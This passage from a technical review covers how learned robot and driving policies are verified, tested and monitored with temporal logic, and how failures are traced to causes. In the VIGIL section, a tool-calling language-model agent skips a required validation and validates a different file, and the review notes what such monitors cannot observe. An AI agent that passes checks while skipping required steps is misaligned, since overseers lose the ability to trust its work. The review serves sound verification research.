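Hidden states are harder to model because they consist of continuous numbers. Rounding ten such numbers to four levels each gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, memory states for every physical state, and the rounded network may behave differently from the real one. A model can also contain hidden states that no real sequence of observations produces. Marzari and colleagues point out that these lead to false counterexamples, and that existing methods cannot reliably recognise them.

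### What model checkers have found

The published results concern much smaller problems than driving. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a case study named after the tool, examines a neural network that orders platelets for a blood bank. Platelets expire within five days and demand is random, so the network has to avoid both waste and shortages. The model uses two steps per day, one for the order and one for demand, so 200 steps cover 100 days.

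| | Trained network | Full MDP |
|---|---|---|
| States | 5,209 | 1,684,220 |
| Transitions | 41,987 | 20,369,593 |
| Probability of running out within 200 steps | 2.9% | about 3 in 10 billion with the best policy |

The trained network visits only 0.3 per cent of the states, so the check takes little computation. The risk grows with the period. Between 150 and 400 steps, it rose by about 11 per cent on average for every additional 25 steps. The last row also shows that a much better policy exists for the same demand, so random demand alone does not explain the shortages.

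Gross then used "until" to find out how many shortages come without warning. The query

Pr=?[(stock is at least 5 units) U (stock is empty)], within 200 steps

gives 1.5 per cent, so in about half of the cases the stock falls from at least 5 units to nothing in one day. Gross concludes that the other half follow a gradual decline, which would give staff time to react. The formula does not support quite so much. It separates runs in which the stock never fell below 5 from those in which it did at some earlier point, perhaps weeks before, and the stock may have recovered in between. To count only useful warnings, the query would need an automaton that remembers whether the stock was low on the previous day.

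Checking a whole sequence of decisions can also give the opposite result from counting correct ones. In the weight-programming study by Gross, language models wrote the weights of small networks directly, without training. One task was to control a taxi that has to complete two jobs and must never carry a passenger when it has less than 4 units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in only 37.9 per cent of the states but met the requirement with probability 1. A repair raised this share to 98.4 per cent, but the repaired network met the requirement with probability 0. The share counts every state equally, including those the taxi never visits, whereas one wrong decision on the taxi's route is enough to break the requirement. A further repair, this time using the model checker's result, made the network safe again.

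In the same study, six networks completed two jobs with probability 1, but when Gross extended the task to three jobs, two of the networks completed the third with probability 0. The original query stopped at the second job, so it could not show what the taxi would do afterwards.

*COOL-MC* (2026), a study of maintenance policies for a network of bridges, states that the induced chain fully characterises a policy's observable behaviour. This is true within the model. But all these tools need a finite set of states and actions and known transition probabilities, and a car with a camera has neither.

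### Checking one decision at a time

Most verification tools for neural policies do not model the environment. Marzari and colleagues divide the field into step-wise methods, which examine a single decision, and multi-step methods, which examine whole traces. Only three of the roughly 17 entries in their table of tools are multi-step.

A step-wise method takes a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and tries to prove that none of the inputs produces a forbidden output. For example, it can prove that when a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, no small error in the distance measurements makes the network choose "forward". For the car, such a proof can rule out event P in some situations. It cannot establish that the brake engages within 1.2 seconds of P, or that M comes before P, because both conditions involve more than one decision.

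Safe single decisions do not guarantee a safe trace. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy can be robust to small disturbances at every step and still become unsafe as errors accumulate. They attribute the shortage of multi-step results to the computation required, since the number of possible situations grows quickly with the length of the trace. They also found no standard benchmarks for comparing multi-step tools.

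### Neural certificates

One multi-step approach works with continuous states, such as exact positions and speeds, which a model checker cannot list. It applies to reach-avoid conditions, which require the system to reach a target before it enters any unsafe state: (not unsafe) U target. To prove that this happens with probability at least ρ, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, look for a certificate. This is a function V that gives every state a non-negative number and meets three conditions:

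1. V is at most 1 in every start state.
2. V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
3. Outside the target, V falls on average by at least a fixed amount in each step, as long as it is below 1/(1 − ρ).

Suppose ρ is 0.99, so that V is at least 100 in unsafe states. The average of V starts at 1 or below and only falls. If the chance of reaching an unsafe state were above 1 per cent, the average would exceed 1, so the chance is at most 1 per cent. The system also cannot stay outside the target forever, because V would have to keep falling, and it cannot drop below zero.

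Badings and colleagues train a second neural network to act as V. A separate program checks the conditions on a grid of points and uses a limit on how steeply V can change to cover the space between the points. For ρ = 0.999999, V must rise from 1 to a million between the start and the unsafe states, so it is very steep and the grid must be extremely fine. They improve on this by training the network on the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14.

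With this change and a better estimate of steepness, they certified four tasks with two state variables each at 99.9999 per cent, in under three minutes per task on average. Of two tasks with three variables, one reached the same level and the other reached 99.99 per cent. A task with four variables reached 99.99 per cent within 90 minutes, but in only five of ten attempts. Describing a car and one pedestrian takes more than four variables.

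The search adjusts the policy as well as the certificate, so the proof may apply to a policy slightly different from the one the engineers started with. A reach-avoid condition also contains no deadline. Certifying that the car stops within 1.2 seconds would require adding a clock to the state as another variable.

### Estimating the probability from test runs

Sampling avoids most of these limits. An engineer runs the system many times, checks the formula on each trace and counts the violations. The policy can have memory, sample actions in chunks and use camera images, because the count needs only the result of each run.

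If the true failure probability is p, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 0.0001, this has to be at most 0.05 when p = 0.0001:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000

With one-minute drives, this means 500 hours without a violation. If one violation occurs, the engineer needs about 47,000 runs in total to reach the same conclusion. With no violations, the number of runs needed is approximately n = 3/p, so showing that the violation probability is ten times lower takes ten times as many runs.

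Small tests therefore establish little by themselves. Ma and colleagues had a four-legged robot perform a task 50 times, and it succeeded every time. By the formula above, this result is still compatible with a failure probability of up to 5.8 per cent. Their case for a much lower probability relies on a mathematical analysis of how far the robot can stray from its planned path.

The runs also have to be independent. Driving the same quiet route for 500 hours does not give 30,000 independent tests. Repeating the whole test can also mislead. Suppose engineers retrain the policy and restart the count after each failure, and every version has a failure probability of exactly 0.0001. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, so after 20 versions the chance that at least one has passed is 64 per cent.

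### Searching for likely failures

When failures are rare, the car drives safely in most random runs. Adaptive stress testing searches for failures directly and, unlike ordinary falsification, is designed to find the likely ones. As in black box safety validation, an adversary controls the disturbances in a simulator, and it can also control the policy's random draws. Each step adds the log probability of the chosen disturbance to the adversary's score. A run that ends without a failure receives a large penalty, usually smaller if the car came close to failing. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely trace that ends in failure gets the highest score.

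Suppose the search finds two failures in the running example. In the first, the monitor breaks down at one particular step (probability 0.0001) and an unsafe command comes at a later one (0.001), for a combined probability of 1 in 10 million. In the second, an unsafe command comes at one particular step (0.001) while the computer is overloaded (0.01), so the brake is late. The combined probability is 1 in 100,000. The uneventful steps contribute almost the same factor to both traces, so the search reports the late brake as the more likely failure.

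Over a whole drive, however, the broken monitor is the greater risk. The late brake can happen at any of 600 steps, for a total probability of about 0.6 per cent. The monitor's breakdown and the unsafe command can fall on nearly 180,000 pairs of steps, for the total of 1.5 per cent calculated earlier. Adaptive stress testing shows engineers how the car is likely to fail, but the score of a single trace does not measure how often that kind of failure occurs. This matters most for order conditions, because the same order can arise at many different times.

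### When the simulator is wrong

Both sampling and stress testing usually take place in a simulator, and their results hold only as far as the simulator resembles the real system. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, trained very small networks to fly a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. A network passed their check if sampling showed, with 99 per cent confidence, that it would fail in at most 1 per cent of simulated scenarios. If no run fails, 459 independent runs are enough to show this.

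Cao and colleagues compared networks that controlled the rotors alone with networks that corrected the commands of a conventional controller. The second design did better in simulation, where all five network sizes passed at 50 commands a second, compared with three of five for the first design. On the real quadrotor, the best network of the second design crashed at both 50 and 100 commands a second, while the best of the first design completed the course. They blame the conventional controller, whose design relied on an approximate model of the aircraft. In a simulation with the manufacturer's own model, the second design again did better.

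The crash is consistent with the statistics because they covered only scenarios drawn from the first simulator, with its starting positions and noise. More runs in that simulator would have made the estimate more precise without revealing the problem.

Conditions can also change after an accurate test. The platelet model uses demand figures from one regional blood bank in the Netherlands, and Gross cautions that the results may not apply to hospitals with different demand. An engineer who knows the range of the driving policy's unsafe-command rate across motorway and town can use it as an interval in the model, but 30,000 successful motorway drives provide no estimate of the rate in town.

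## Events and requirements that are only partly defined

To estimate how often a policy violates a formula, engineers need the formula and a way to identify its events in a trace. With learned controllers, either can be missing. An event is undefined if there is no agreed test for it on the trace. For example, "the policy has noticed the pedestrian" is undefined for a network that maps images straight to steering and braking, because the network has no variable for noticing. A requirement is missing if nobody has decided what should happen, such as whether a robot may do two subtasks in either order.

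### One run, several verdicts

Suppose a robot with two arms has to put a cup on a tray and close a drawer. In one run, the cup touches the tray at 3.8 seconds, the gripper lets go of it at 4.2, and the cup stops wobbling at 4.6. The other arm closes the drawer at 4.4 seconds. Let C mean that the cup is on the tray and D that the drawer is closed. If the cup has to come first, the formula is

(not D) U (C and not D)

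If the drawer has to come first, C and D swap places in the formula. If either order is acceptable, the formula is F C and F D.

| Test for "the cup is on the tray" | C begins | Cup first | Drawer first | Either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cup touches the tray | 3.8 s | true | false | true |
| The gripper lets go | 4.2 s | true | false | true |
| The cup stops moving | 4.6 s | false | true | true |

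The rows differ because "on the tray" is undefined, and the columns differ because the instruction does not specify an order. An engineer can choose a test for C, but only the person who wants the task done can say whether the order matters. Better sensors would not resolve either question. It makes sense to settle the order first, because if either order is acceptable, all three tests give the same result.

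### Predicates computed from learned representations

Engineers can define an event by example when they have no measurement for it. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, do this with an encoder, a pretrained neural network that turns each camera image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar scenes usually get similar embeddings. To define "the cup is on the tray", an engineer supplies one or more photographs of a cup on a tray. The predicate is true at step t if the current image is close enough to at least one of them:

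min d(z_t, g) ≤ ε, over all target embeddings g

Here z_t is the embedding of the current image, d is a distance and ε is a threshold. Embedding temporal logic (ETL) combines such predicates with the usual operators "always", "eventually" and "until".

In one example, the predicate is "the object is not grasped" and the threshold is 0.409. The distances at four successive steps are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the predicate becomes false at the fourth step, when the gripper has the object. With a threshold of 0.40, the grasp would seem to happen one step earlier, and with 0.43, the monitor would not detect it at the fourth step.

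An ETL predicate for a pedestrian would be true when the image resembles pictures of someone in the road. This establishes that a pedestrian is visible, but not that the policy has detected one. Even if the encoder is part of the policy, the later layers may not use what it has encoded.

### Choosing the threshold

Kapoor and colleagues offer two ways to set ε, and both need runs in which the correct answer for every frame is known. One picks the threshold with the highest F1 score, which balances precision (the share of detections that are right) against recall (the share of true frames that the predicate detects):

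F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives.

The other method, conformal calibration, is for cases where a miss is worse than a false alarm. It takes the largest distance in each calibration run among the frames where the event really holds. It then sorts these n values and uses the k-th smallest as the threshold, with

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

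For 40 runs and α = 0.1, this is the 37th smallest value. If a new run comes from the same conditions, the predicate has at least a 90 per cent probability of detecting every true frame in it. The guarantee does not limit false positives.

### How a timing error reverses an order

Suppose everyone agrees that the cup is on the tray once the gripper lets go, at 4.2 seconds. If the predicate becomes true 0.3 seconds late, at 4.5, the drawer seems to have closed first. In general, let X happen at time x and Y later at time y, and let e_X and e_Y be the errors in their detected times, with positive values for late detection. The apparent order reverses when

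e_X − e_Y > y − x

If each detection time can be off by at most e in either direction, the order is certain only for events more than 2e apart. A monitor could report "undecided" for events closer together. The cup and the drawer are 0.2 seconds apart, so their order is certain only if each detection is off by less than 0.1 seconds, which is one frame at ten frames a second.

Conformal calibration does not prevent reversals. A predicate that detects every true frame cannot begin late, but it can begin too early. A drawer still open by a centimetre may look closed, so D might begin at 4.0 seconds and appear to precede the cup. Both predicates would then satisfy their guarantees, but the monitor would report the wrong order.

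### What the experiments found about order

Kapoor and colleagues first tested ETL on a simulated car that moves between regions of a small square. With the F1 threshold, the predicate for reaching region A had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.83. Conformal calibration raised the recall to 0.93 and lowered the precision to 0.79. The predicate agreed with the true state in 98.6 per cent of frames, but the figures imply that the car was in region A in only about 5 per cent of frames, so a predicate that was never true would have agreed in about 95 per cent. The monitor was right about the sequence "A, then B" in every test run, and about the order of grasping and placing in all 24 test runs of a simulated robot arm.

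They then compared ETL with Qwen2-VL on recordings of real robot arms. Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, received a description of each phase and judged whether the robot had completed it.

| Task | Phases | ETL: F1 | ETL: order | Qwen2-VL: F1 | Qwen2-VL: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, then paper | 2 | 0.968 | right | 0.493 | right |
| Tap, then spoon | 2 | 0.839 | wrong | 0.292 | right |
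| Chain of four steps | 4 | 0.531 | right | 0.585 | wrong |
| White cloth, then blue cloth | 3 | 0.884 | right | 0.335 | wrong |
| Bottles, then stove | 3 | 0.844 | right | 0.244 | wrong |

Accuracy on single frames did not predict accuracy on order. ETL got the order wrong on a task with an F1 score of 0.839 and right on one with 0.531. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the mistake to phases that the encoder represents too similarly. Five episodes are too few to estimate an error rate, and per-frame and per-episode scores do not measure timing error in seconds.

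A further test on 15 recordings shows that a weak predicate can pass an order check. The formula required the robot to hold an object and release it later. The monitor gave the correct answer in all 15 cases, although the "release" predicate had a precision of 0.162 and a recall of 1. The predicate matched the true state in 16.3 per cent of frames, which means it evaluated to true in almost every frame. An arm approaching an object with an open gripper looks much like one that has just released an object.

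The order check passed because its formula requires only a release some time after a hold, and a release predicate that is always true meets that condition. The researchers had also selected recordings that contained a grasp followed by a release, so a monitor that always returned "satisfied" would have scored just as well. The stricter formula "no release until the robot has held the object" would have counted nearly all 15 recordings as violations, because the release predicate was already true at the start.

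Even the correct answers in this test depend on how holding and releasing are defined. The gripper's position is measured from 0 (open) to 1 (closed). The robot counts as holding an object when this value is above 0.5, and as having released it when the value later falls below 0.15. Under this definition, a gripper that closes on nothing would still count as holding an object.

### Terms that the log does not contain

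Sometimes a term has no counterpart in the log. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats every condition on such a term as false. VIGIL monitors language-model agents that act by calling software tools. It records each call's action, arguments and output, and whether the call succeeded, and it checks the sequence of calls against a set of rules. The rules can use only terms that occur in the run, so a term with no counterpart there matches nothing.

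Two of VIGIL's rule forms show the effect. A precedence rule requires an earlier Y for every X, and a response rule requires a later Y for every X. Suppose the car's log records braking but has no entry for noticing a pedestrian:

| Rule | Form | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The car brakes only after it has noticed the pedestrian. | Precedence | Violated whenever the car brakes |
| After noticing a pedestrian, the car brakes. | Response | Satisfied, even if the car never brakes |

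Neither verdict says anything about the car's driving. Both follow from the missing entry.

For tool calls, the convention makes sense because VIGIL assumes it records all of them. Li and colleagues describe an agent that processes video from a moving car. One tool estimates the camera's motion, and another uses the estimate to find moving objects. A rule requires the agent to validate the estimate before using it. The agent skips this step but validates the final result, so each call looks correct on its own. VIGIL's rule requires validation of the same file that the next tool uses, so validating a different file does not satisfy it. If the log is complete and contains no validation of the estimate, the agent did not validate it.

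This reasoning fails for anything that happens inside a tool, such as a check within a script, and Li and colleagues say that VIGIL cannot observe such behaviour. Whether a policy has noticed something is hidden in the same way. When VIGIL translates written instructions into rules, it reports clauses that it cannot match to the run as "unsupported". It would be right to report clauses about noticing that way too. To do so reliably, a monitor needs a list of the events its log can record. Without one, it cannot tell from the run whether a missing entry means that the event did not happen or that the log could not record it.

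On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL found 95.8 per cent of the violations, and 89.6 per cent of its reports were correct. It also found 34 confirmed violations in 216 runs with published tools. One exposed a defect in NVIDIA's written specification, which the maintainer acknowledged. VIGIL's bounded response rule counts events, so it can require an answer within the next five calls but not within 1.2 seconds.

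### Formulas translated from instructions

If nobody has written a requirement as a formula, a language model can derive one from the user's instruction. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.4 to write a signal temporal logic formula from the instruction, a camera image and a fixed library of predicates and skills. A planner then splits the formula into subtasks, and a controller carries them out while a monitor tracks the formula's robustness.

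The formula has a prescribed shape. Safety conditions apply throughout, and the goals normally follow one another in separate time windows. For the cup and the drawer, the model might write

F[0,10] C and F[10,20] D

A run that closes the drawer at 4 seconds and places the cup at 12 violates this formula because the translation added an order that the user never asked for. The added order does little harm as long as the formula only guides the robot, but an analyst who later uses the formula to judge failures would count an acceptable run as a violation.

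Torshizi and colleagues tested STeP on 49 simulated tasks with added constraints. They counted a run as a "safe success" if the robot completed the task and met every constraint. SmolVLA is a policy that acts directly on the instruction, and the cost-function version uses STeP's design without temporal logic.

| Constraint | Tasks | STeP | SmolVLA | Cost-function version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as keeping out of an area | 23 | 74% | 22% | 17% |
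| Logical, such as order | 8 | 100% | 25% | 67% |
| Temporal, such as deadlines | 11 | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Combined | 7 | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 49 | 80% | 14% | 20% |

STeP handled ordering requirements more easily than timing requirements. Its controller looks only 1.6 seconds ahead, so a distant deadline hardly affects what it does now. It can wait if it is early but can do little to catch up if it is late.

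The results do not score the formulas separately, so they do not show whether a failure came from a wrong formula or from poor control. A robot could also succeed despite a flawed formula. One result on another benchmark suggests that translation is a source of failure. STeP succeeded in 54 to 89 per cent of cases under five kinds of change to the tasks, but in only 16 per cent when the changes affected the goal, for example from "open" to "turn on". Torshizi and colleagues suggest that the choice of goal predicate is the likely cause.

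Another test used an instruction that left out a necessary step. The robot was told to close a drawer, but not to first remove a ketchup bottle inside that blocked it. When the time window for closing the drawer ran out, the language model received a record of the attempt, including a robustness value that had stopped improving. With up to three such chances to replan, the robot succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 4 of 20 without the record. A failed attempt could reveal the missing step because the drawer could not close until the bottle was removed. If the user only prefers the cup to go first, both orders are physically possible and the robot will get no such signal.

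### Formulas as inputs to the policy

Other systems give the formula directly to the neural policy. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-VLA*, trained a policy for a simulated drone that receives an ordinary instruction and a formula, which might set a minimum distance from a table. The policy first imitated flights that satisfied their formulas, then learned from pairs of similar flights, one that satisfied the formula and one that violated it. The share of flights that satisfied their formulas rose by 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points, and success at the instructed task fell by at most 1.8 points.

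Wang and colleagues drew the formulas at random from a set of templates and assumed that none conflicted with the instruction. Their experiment therefore measures how well the drone complies with a given formula, not whether anyone would want that formula.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions*, replace the instruction altogether. Their policy receives the formula as a graph, in which each operator and predicate is a node. One of their illustrations happens to concern a cup, a tray and a drawer:

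F[0,H] (the cup is on the tray and the drawer is closed)

This formula is satisfied if both conditions hold at the same moment before time H, regardless of which became true first.

On CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot attempts five household subtasks in a row, the policy that received instructions as formulas completed all five in 62.3 per cent of runs, compared with 48.6 per cent for a similar policy that received them in words. The gain depended on special pretraining. With the original language-model weights, the formula version completed 2.7 subtasks on average and the version with words about 3.5. CALVIN supplies one subtask at a time, so it does not test whether the policy follows an order.

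A separate benchmark, Panda, uses complete formulas with several goals, some in a fixed order. The policy given formulas scored 59.6 per cent on formulas it had not seen in training, and the policy given verbal instructions scored 37.0 per cent. Part of the difference may come from extra information in the formulas. Liu and colleagues point out that the formulas always state the order of the goals, while the verbal instructions can leave it implicit. The formulas could state the order because the benchmark's designers had already decided it.

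### Formulas learned from examples

When people cannot state a requirement, they may still be able to recognise good and bad behaviour. Several methods learn temporal formulas from labelled traces, but a good policy that acts at random can have an unlucky run. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, therefore label whole Markov chains, each representing one policy in its environment. Their algorithm has three steps:

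1. List possible formulas, starting with the shortest.
2. Calculate the probability of each formula in every chain, and look for a threshold that separates the good chains from the bad ones.
3. If no single formula separates them, combine several with "and" or "or".

In their example, an agent in an office should fetch coffee, take it to a desk and avoid a decoration on the way. One possible result is

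Pr≥0.9[F(coffee and F office)] and Pr≥0.9[G not decoration]

The learned formula depends heavily on the bad examples. Suppose all the good policies put the cup on the tray and then close the drawer. If the bad ones never close the drawer, "eventually the drawer is closed" already separates the two groups, so the algorithm stops there and the formula does not mention order. It includes the order only if some bad policies close the drawer first, so whoever labelled them must already have decided that this order was wrong.

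Thresholds have the same weakness. If the good policies satisfy a formula with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.97 and the bad ones with 0.2 and 0.4, any threshold between 0.4 and 0.95 separates the two groups. Roy and colleagues note that the solution need not be unique. They test the formula itself, but only against the labels.

### Behaviour trees and trace segments

Temporal behaviour trees let an analyst see which part of a task went wrong. Each leaf is a signal temporal logic formula for one subtask, and the other nodes combine subtasks. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, use four kinds of node:

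- **Sequence**: the trace can be cut at some point so that the part before the cut satisfies one subtask and the part after it satisfies the next.
- **Parallel**: at least M of the subtasks succeed on the same part of the trace.
- **Fallback**: one of several alternatives succeeds.
- **Repetition**: the trace splits into a stated number of parts, and each satisfies the same subtask.

To draw the tree for the cup and the drawer, the analyst has to choose between a sequence node and a parallel node with M = 2, and so has to decide whether the order matters. The tree does not supply this missing requirement. The leaf for the drawer has to describe the closing movement. If it only requires the drawer to be closed at some point, a drawer that closed too early still satisfies it, because it remains closed after the cut.

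A program can find the best way to divide a trace among the leaves and calculate a robustness score for each part. If the cup's part scores 0.3 and the drawer's scores −0.1, the run failed at the drawer. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner average such scores over many runs to find a policy's weakest subtask and can then direct further training towards it.

Policies were trained on six small tasks with 20 random seeds each. On "reach red, then blue", policies trained with either the tree method or an ordinary robustness reward succeeded in every test run. The tree helped more when the policy had to reach a target while avoiding hazards. In a grid world, the success rates were 85 per cent with the tree and 74 per cent with the ordinary reward. With continuous motion, they were 64 and 0 per cent. Finding the best cuts takes a lot of computation for long traces.

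The works differ in how an error in the requirement would affect their results:

| Work | Source of the requirement | Effect of a wrong requirement on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Torshizi and colleagues | Language model, from an instruction | May lower it, but so may poor control |
| Wang and colleagues | Random draw from templates | None |
| Liu and colleagues | The benchmark's own task definitions | None, because the same definitions determine success |
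| Roy and colleagues | Labelled good and bad policies | None if the labels contain the same mistake |
| Krsmanović and Finkbeiner | A person who draws the tree | None, because the same tree determines success |

Only the first of these scores could reveal a misunderstanding of what the user wanted, and it would not identify the cause.

### Failure detectors without a written requirement

Some detectors avoid the problem by looking for signs of trouble in the policy itself. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes one called STAC, which needs no examples of failure. It compares successive action chunks where they overlap in time. Suppose a policy predicts its actions for the next second, then makes a new prediction 0.4 seconds later. The two predictions overlap for 0.6 seconds, and STAC compares which actions were likely under each prediction during that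 period. If steering left was almost certain under the first and steering right was almost certain under the second, the policy is behaving erratically, and STAC's score rises.

A policy can also fail consistently, for example by pushing steadily against a locked door. Agia therefore combines STAC with a vision-language model that checks whether the task is making progress. FIPER, another detector that needs no examples of failure, raises an alarm if the observations are unlike those from successful runs and the policy's possible actions are also widely spread.

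Engineers set the thresholds of such detectors from successful runs. If 95 per cent of successful runs stay below the threshold, about 5 per cent of new ones will cause a false alarm, as long as conditions stay the same. This calibration does not limit the share of failures that the detector misses. Conformal calibration in ETL limits that share but not the rate of false alarms. Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when failures are rare. If 100 of 1,000 runs fail and a detector finds 80 of them, false alarms on 5 per cent of the 900 successful runs add 45 more alarms, so more than a third of all alarms are false.

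Kapoor and colleagues compared ETL with two other detectors that learn only from successful runs. PCA-kmeans measures how far an image is from the nearest group of familiar images, and logpZO estimates how probable the image is.

| Simulated task | ETL | logpZO | PCA-kmeans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0.897 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| Sorting blocks | 0.593 | 0.534 | 0.585 |
| Picking up and placing an object | 0.961 | 0.992 | 0.815 |
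| Average F1 score | 0.817 | 0.790 | 0.751 |

ETL was only slightly better on average, and logpZO was better on one task. A written target therefore adds little to a simple alarm, but it lets an engineer tell which condition the robot violated.

An alarm from STAC or FIPER gives a time but does not identify a broken order or a missed deadline. Some violations may cause no alarm at all:

| Behaviour | Requirement | Likely result from STAC | Correct verdict |
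|---|---|---|---|
| The robot closes the drawer first, without hesitation. | Cup first | No alarm | Failure |
| The robot turns from the cup to the drawer halfway, then completes both. | Either order | Alarm | Success |
| The car brakes smoothly but 0.3 s too late. | Braking deadline | No alarm | Failure |

FIPER might treat the first case differently. If every successful example put the cup on the tray first, a run that starts with the drawer would look unfamiliar, which is one of the two signs FIPER needs to raise an alarm. The examples would then favour one order even if the user had no preference and the engineers who collected them never considered the order.

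## Which event in a sequence caused the failure

A trace that violates a formula contains everything that happened in the run, including events that had nothing to do with the violation. Suppose the car's monitor fails at 40 seconds, the sun comes out at 45, the policy issues an unsafe command at 50, and the car then crashes. The trace does not show which of these events contributed to the crash. Caltais, Guetlein and Leue (2019) point out the same problem with model checkers in *Causality for General LTL-definable Properties*: the traces they return can be very long and often contain many irrelevant events. To find a cause, an analyst has to ask what would have happened if an event had been different.

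### But-for causes and actual causes

An event is a but-for cause of a failure if both happened and the failure would not have happened without the event. This test gives the wrong answer when something else would have caused the same failure. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two standard examples. In the first, an example of preemption, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Her throw is not a but-for cause, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without it. In the second, an example of over-determination, two arsonists drop matches in a forest, and neither match is a but-for cause because either is enough to start the fire.

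Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause deals with such cases. Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations*, use Halpern's modified version, in which a set of events is an actual cause if three conditions hold:

1. The events and the failure all happened.
2. Changing the events, while holding some other facts as they really were, would have prevented the failure.
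3. No smaller set of events meets the first two conditions.

The facts held in place are called a contingency. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so an analyst may hold that fact in place and remove Suzy's throw. The bottle then survives, which makes her throw an actual cause. In this version of the definition, the two matches are an actual cause only as a pair, while Halpern and Pearl's original definition counts each match as a cause by itself.

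Preemption can easily occur with a policy that makes repeated errors. Suppose that without the unsafe command at 50 seconds, the car would have driven on and the policy would have issued another at 55, also causing a crash. The first command is then not a but-for cause of the crash, but it is still an actual cause, because no second command occurred in the real run and the analyst can hold that fact fixed.

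Analysts usually apply these definitions to events that either happen or do not. To test whether order caused a failure, they also need to keep both events and change only which comes first. Some methods deliberately omit this test. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) acknowledges that the order of actions can cause a violation in a race condition, where the result depends on which program acts first, but excludes such cases from its analysis.

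### Removing and reversing the events

The table applies these tests to the crash but omits the sun. As before, the monitor takes 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to detect an unsafe command, the whole response takes at most 1.1 seconds, and the brake has to engage within 1.2 seconds.

| Change to the run | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None: M at 40 s, P at 50 s | The brake never engages. | Crash |
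| Remove M | The brake engages by 51.1 s. | No crash, so M is a but-for cause |
| Remove P | The policy issues no unsafe command. | No crash, so P is a but-for cause |
| Reverse the order: P at 40 s, M at 50 s | The brake engages by 41.1 s, long before the monitor fails. | No crash, so the order is a cause |
| Reverse it narrowly: P at 50 s, M at 50.05 s | The monitor fails before it can detect the command. | Crash |

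The last row is the kind of crash that the condition "M before P" misses, and it limits what we can conclude about order. Reversing two events means moving at least one of them in time, and the result can depend on how far it moves.

### Event order logic and causality checking

The table tests one run at a time. Causality checking, which Leitner-Fischer and Leue developed in 2013, goes through all the runs of a model, sorts them into good and bad ones, and looks for patterns of events that explain the bad ones. It expresses these patterns in event order logic, where an event's name means that the event happens at some point. The logic has the ordinary "and", an ordered "and" for "first X, then Y", and operators for stating that something holds between two events, until an event, or after it.

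A pattern is a cause if it meets four conditions:

1. At least one bad run matches it.
2. At least one good run does not match it.
3. Every run that matches it is bad.
4. No more general pattern meets the first three conditions.

Suppose that a working monitor stops the car instantly and that the model contains only the events M and P, each occurring at most once. The model has five runs: neither event, M alone, P alone, P then M, and M then P, which is the only bad one.

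| Pattern | Good run that matches it | Cause? |
|---|---|---|
| M | M alone | no |
| P | P alone | no |
| M and P, in any order | P then M | no |
| M then P | none | yes |

A separate test, the order condition, determines whether the order of events is causal. The order is not causal if some bad run has the same events in a different order. No such run exists here, so the order of M and P is causal. The result looks like a cut sequence, but it comes from the runs of a model, so it doesn't require drawing a fault tree first.

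This verdict depends on the monitor acting instantly. In a more realistic model, the run "P then M" is bad if the monitor fails 0.05 seconds after the command. Under the order condition, one such run is enough to rule out the order as a cause, even though the order decided the outcome when the events were ten seconds apart. "P then M" does not explain the new crash either, because that sequence is harmless if the brake engages between the two events.

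### From safety properties to all of linear temporal logic

The 2013 method covers only safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. A finite trace can violate a safety property, but only an infinite trace can violate a liveness property, which states that something good eventually happens. Model checkers represent such an infinite trace as a lasso, a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever. In 2019, Caltais and colleagues extended event order logic with an operator for events that recur in the loop, so the method covers every property linear temporal logic can express.

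Their example is an elevator that serves three floors and always goes to the lower floor first. Someone presses the button on floor 2, but people on floors 0 and 1 keep pressing theirs, so the elevator never gets to floor 2. The full list of events in this trace is not a cause, because a run with the same events in the same order could also include a stop at floor 2. The pattern therefore has to state that a certain event does not occur. After Caltais and colleagues add this and remove everything unnecessary, the cause is

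the button on floor 2 is pressed, and the elevator never reaches floor 2 afterwards

This meets all the conditions, but it only restates the violation. It omits the repeated button presses on the lower floors, which an engineer would want to know about, because the pattern has to be as general as possible. The same happens in the car example if the analyst adds the brake to the list of events and a broken monitor is the only reason the brake can fail to engage. The most general pattern is then "P, and B never follows", which leaves out the monitor. To get a useful explanation, the analyst has to leave the missing response out of the list of possible causes.

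Caltais and colleagues prove that their patterns cover every bad run and no good ones. The proof assumes that the program has gone through all the runs. They call this the main challenge for an implementation, which they had not yet built.

### Delays as causes

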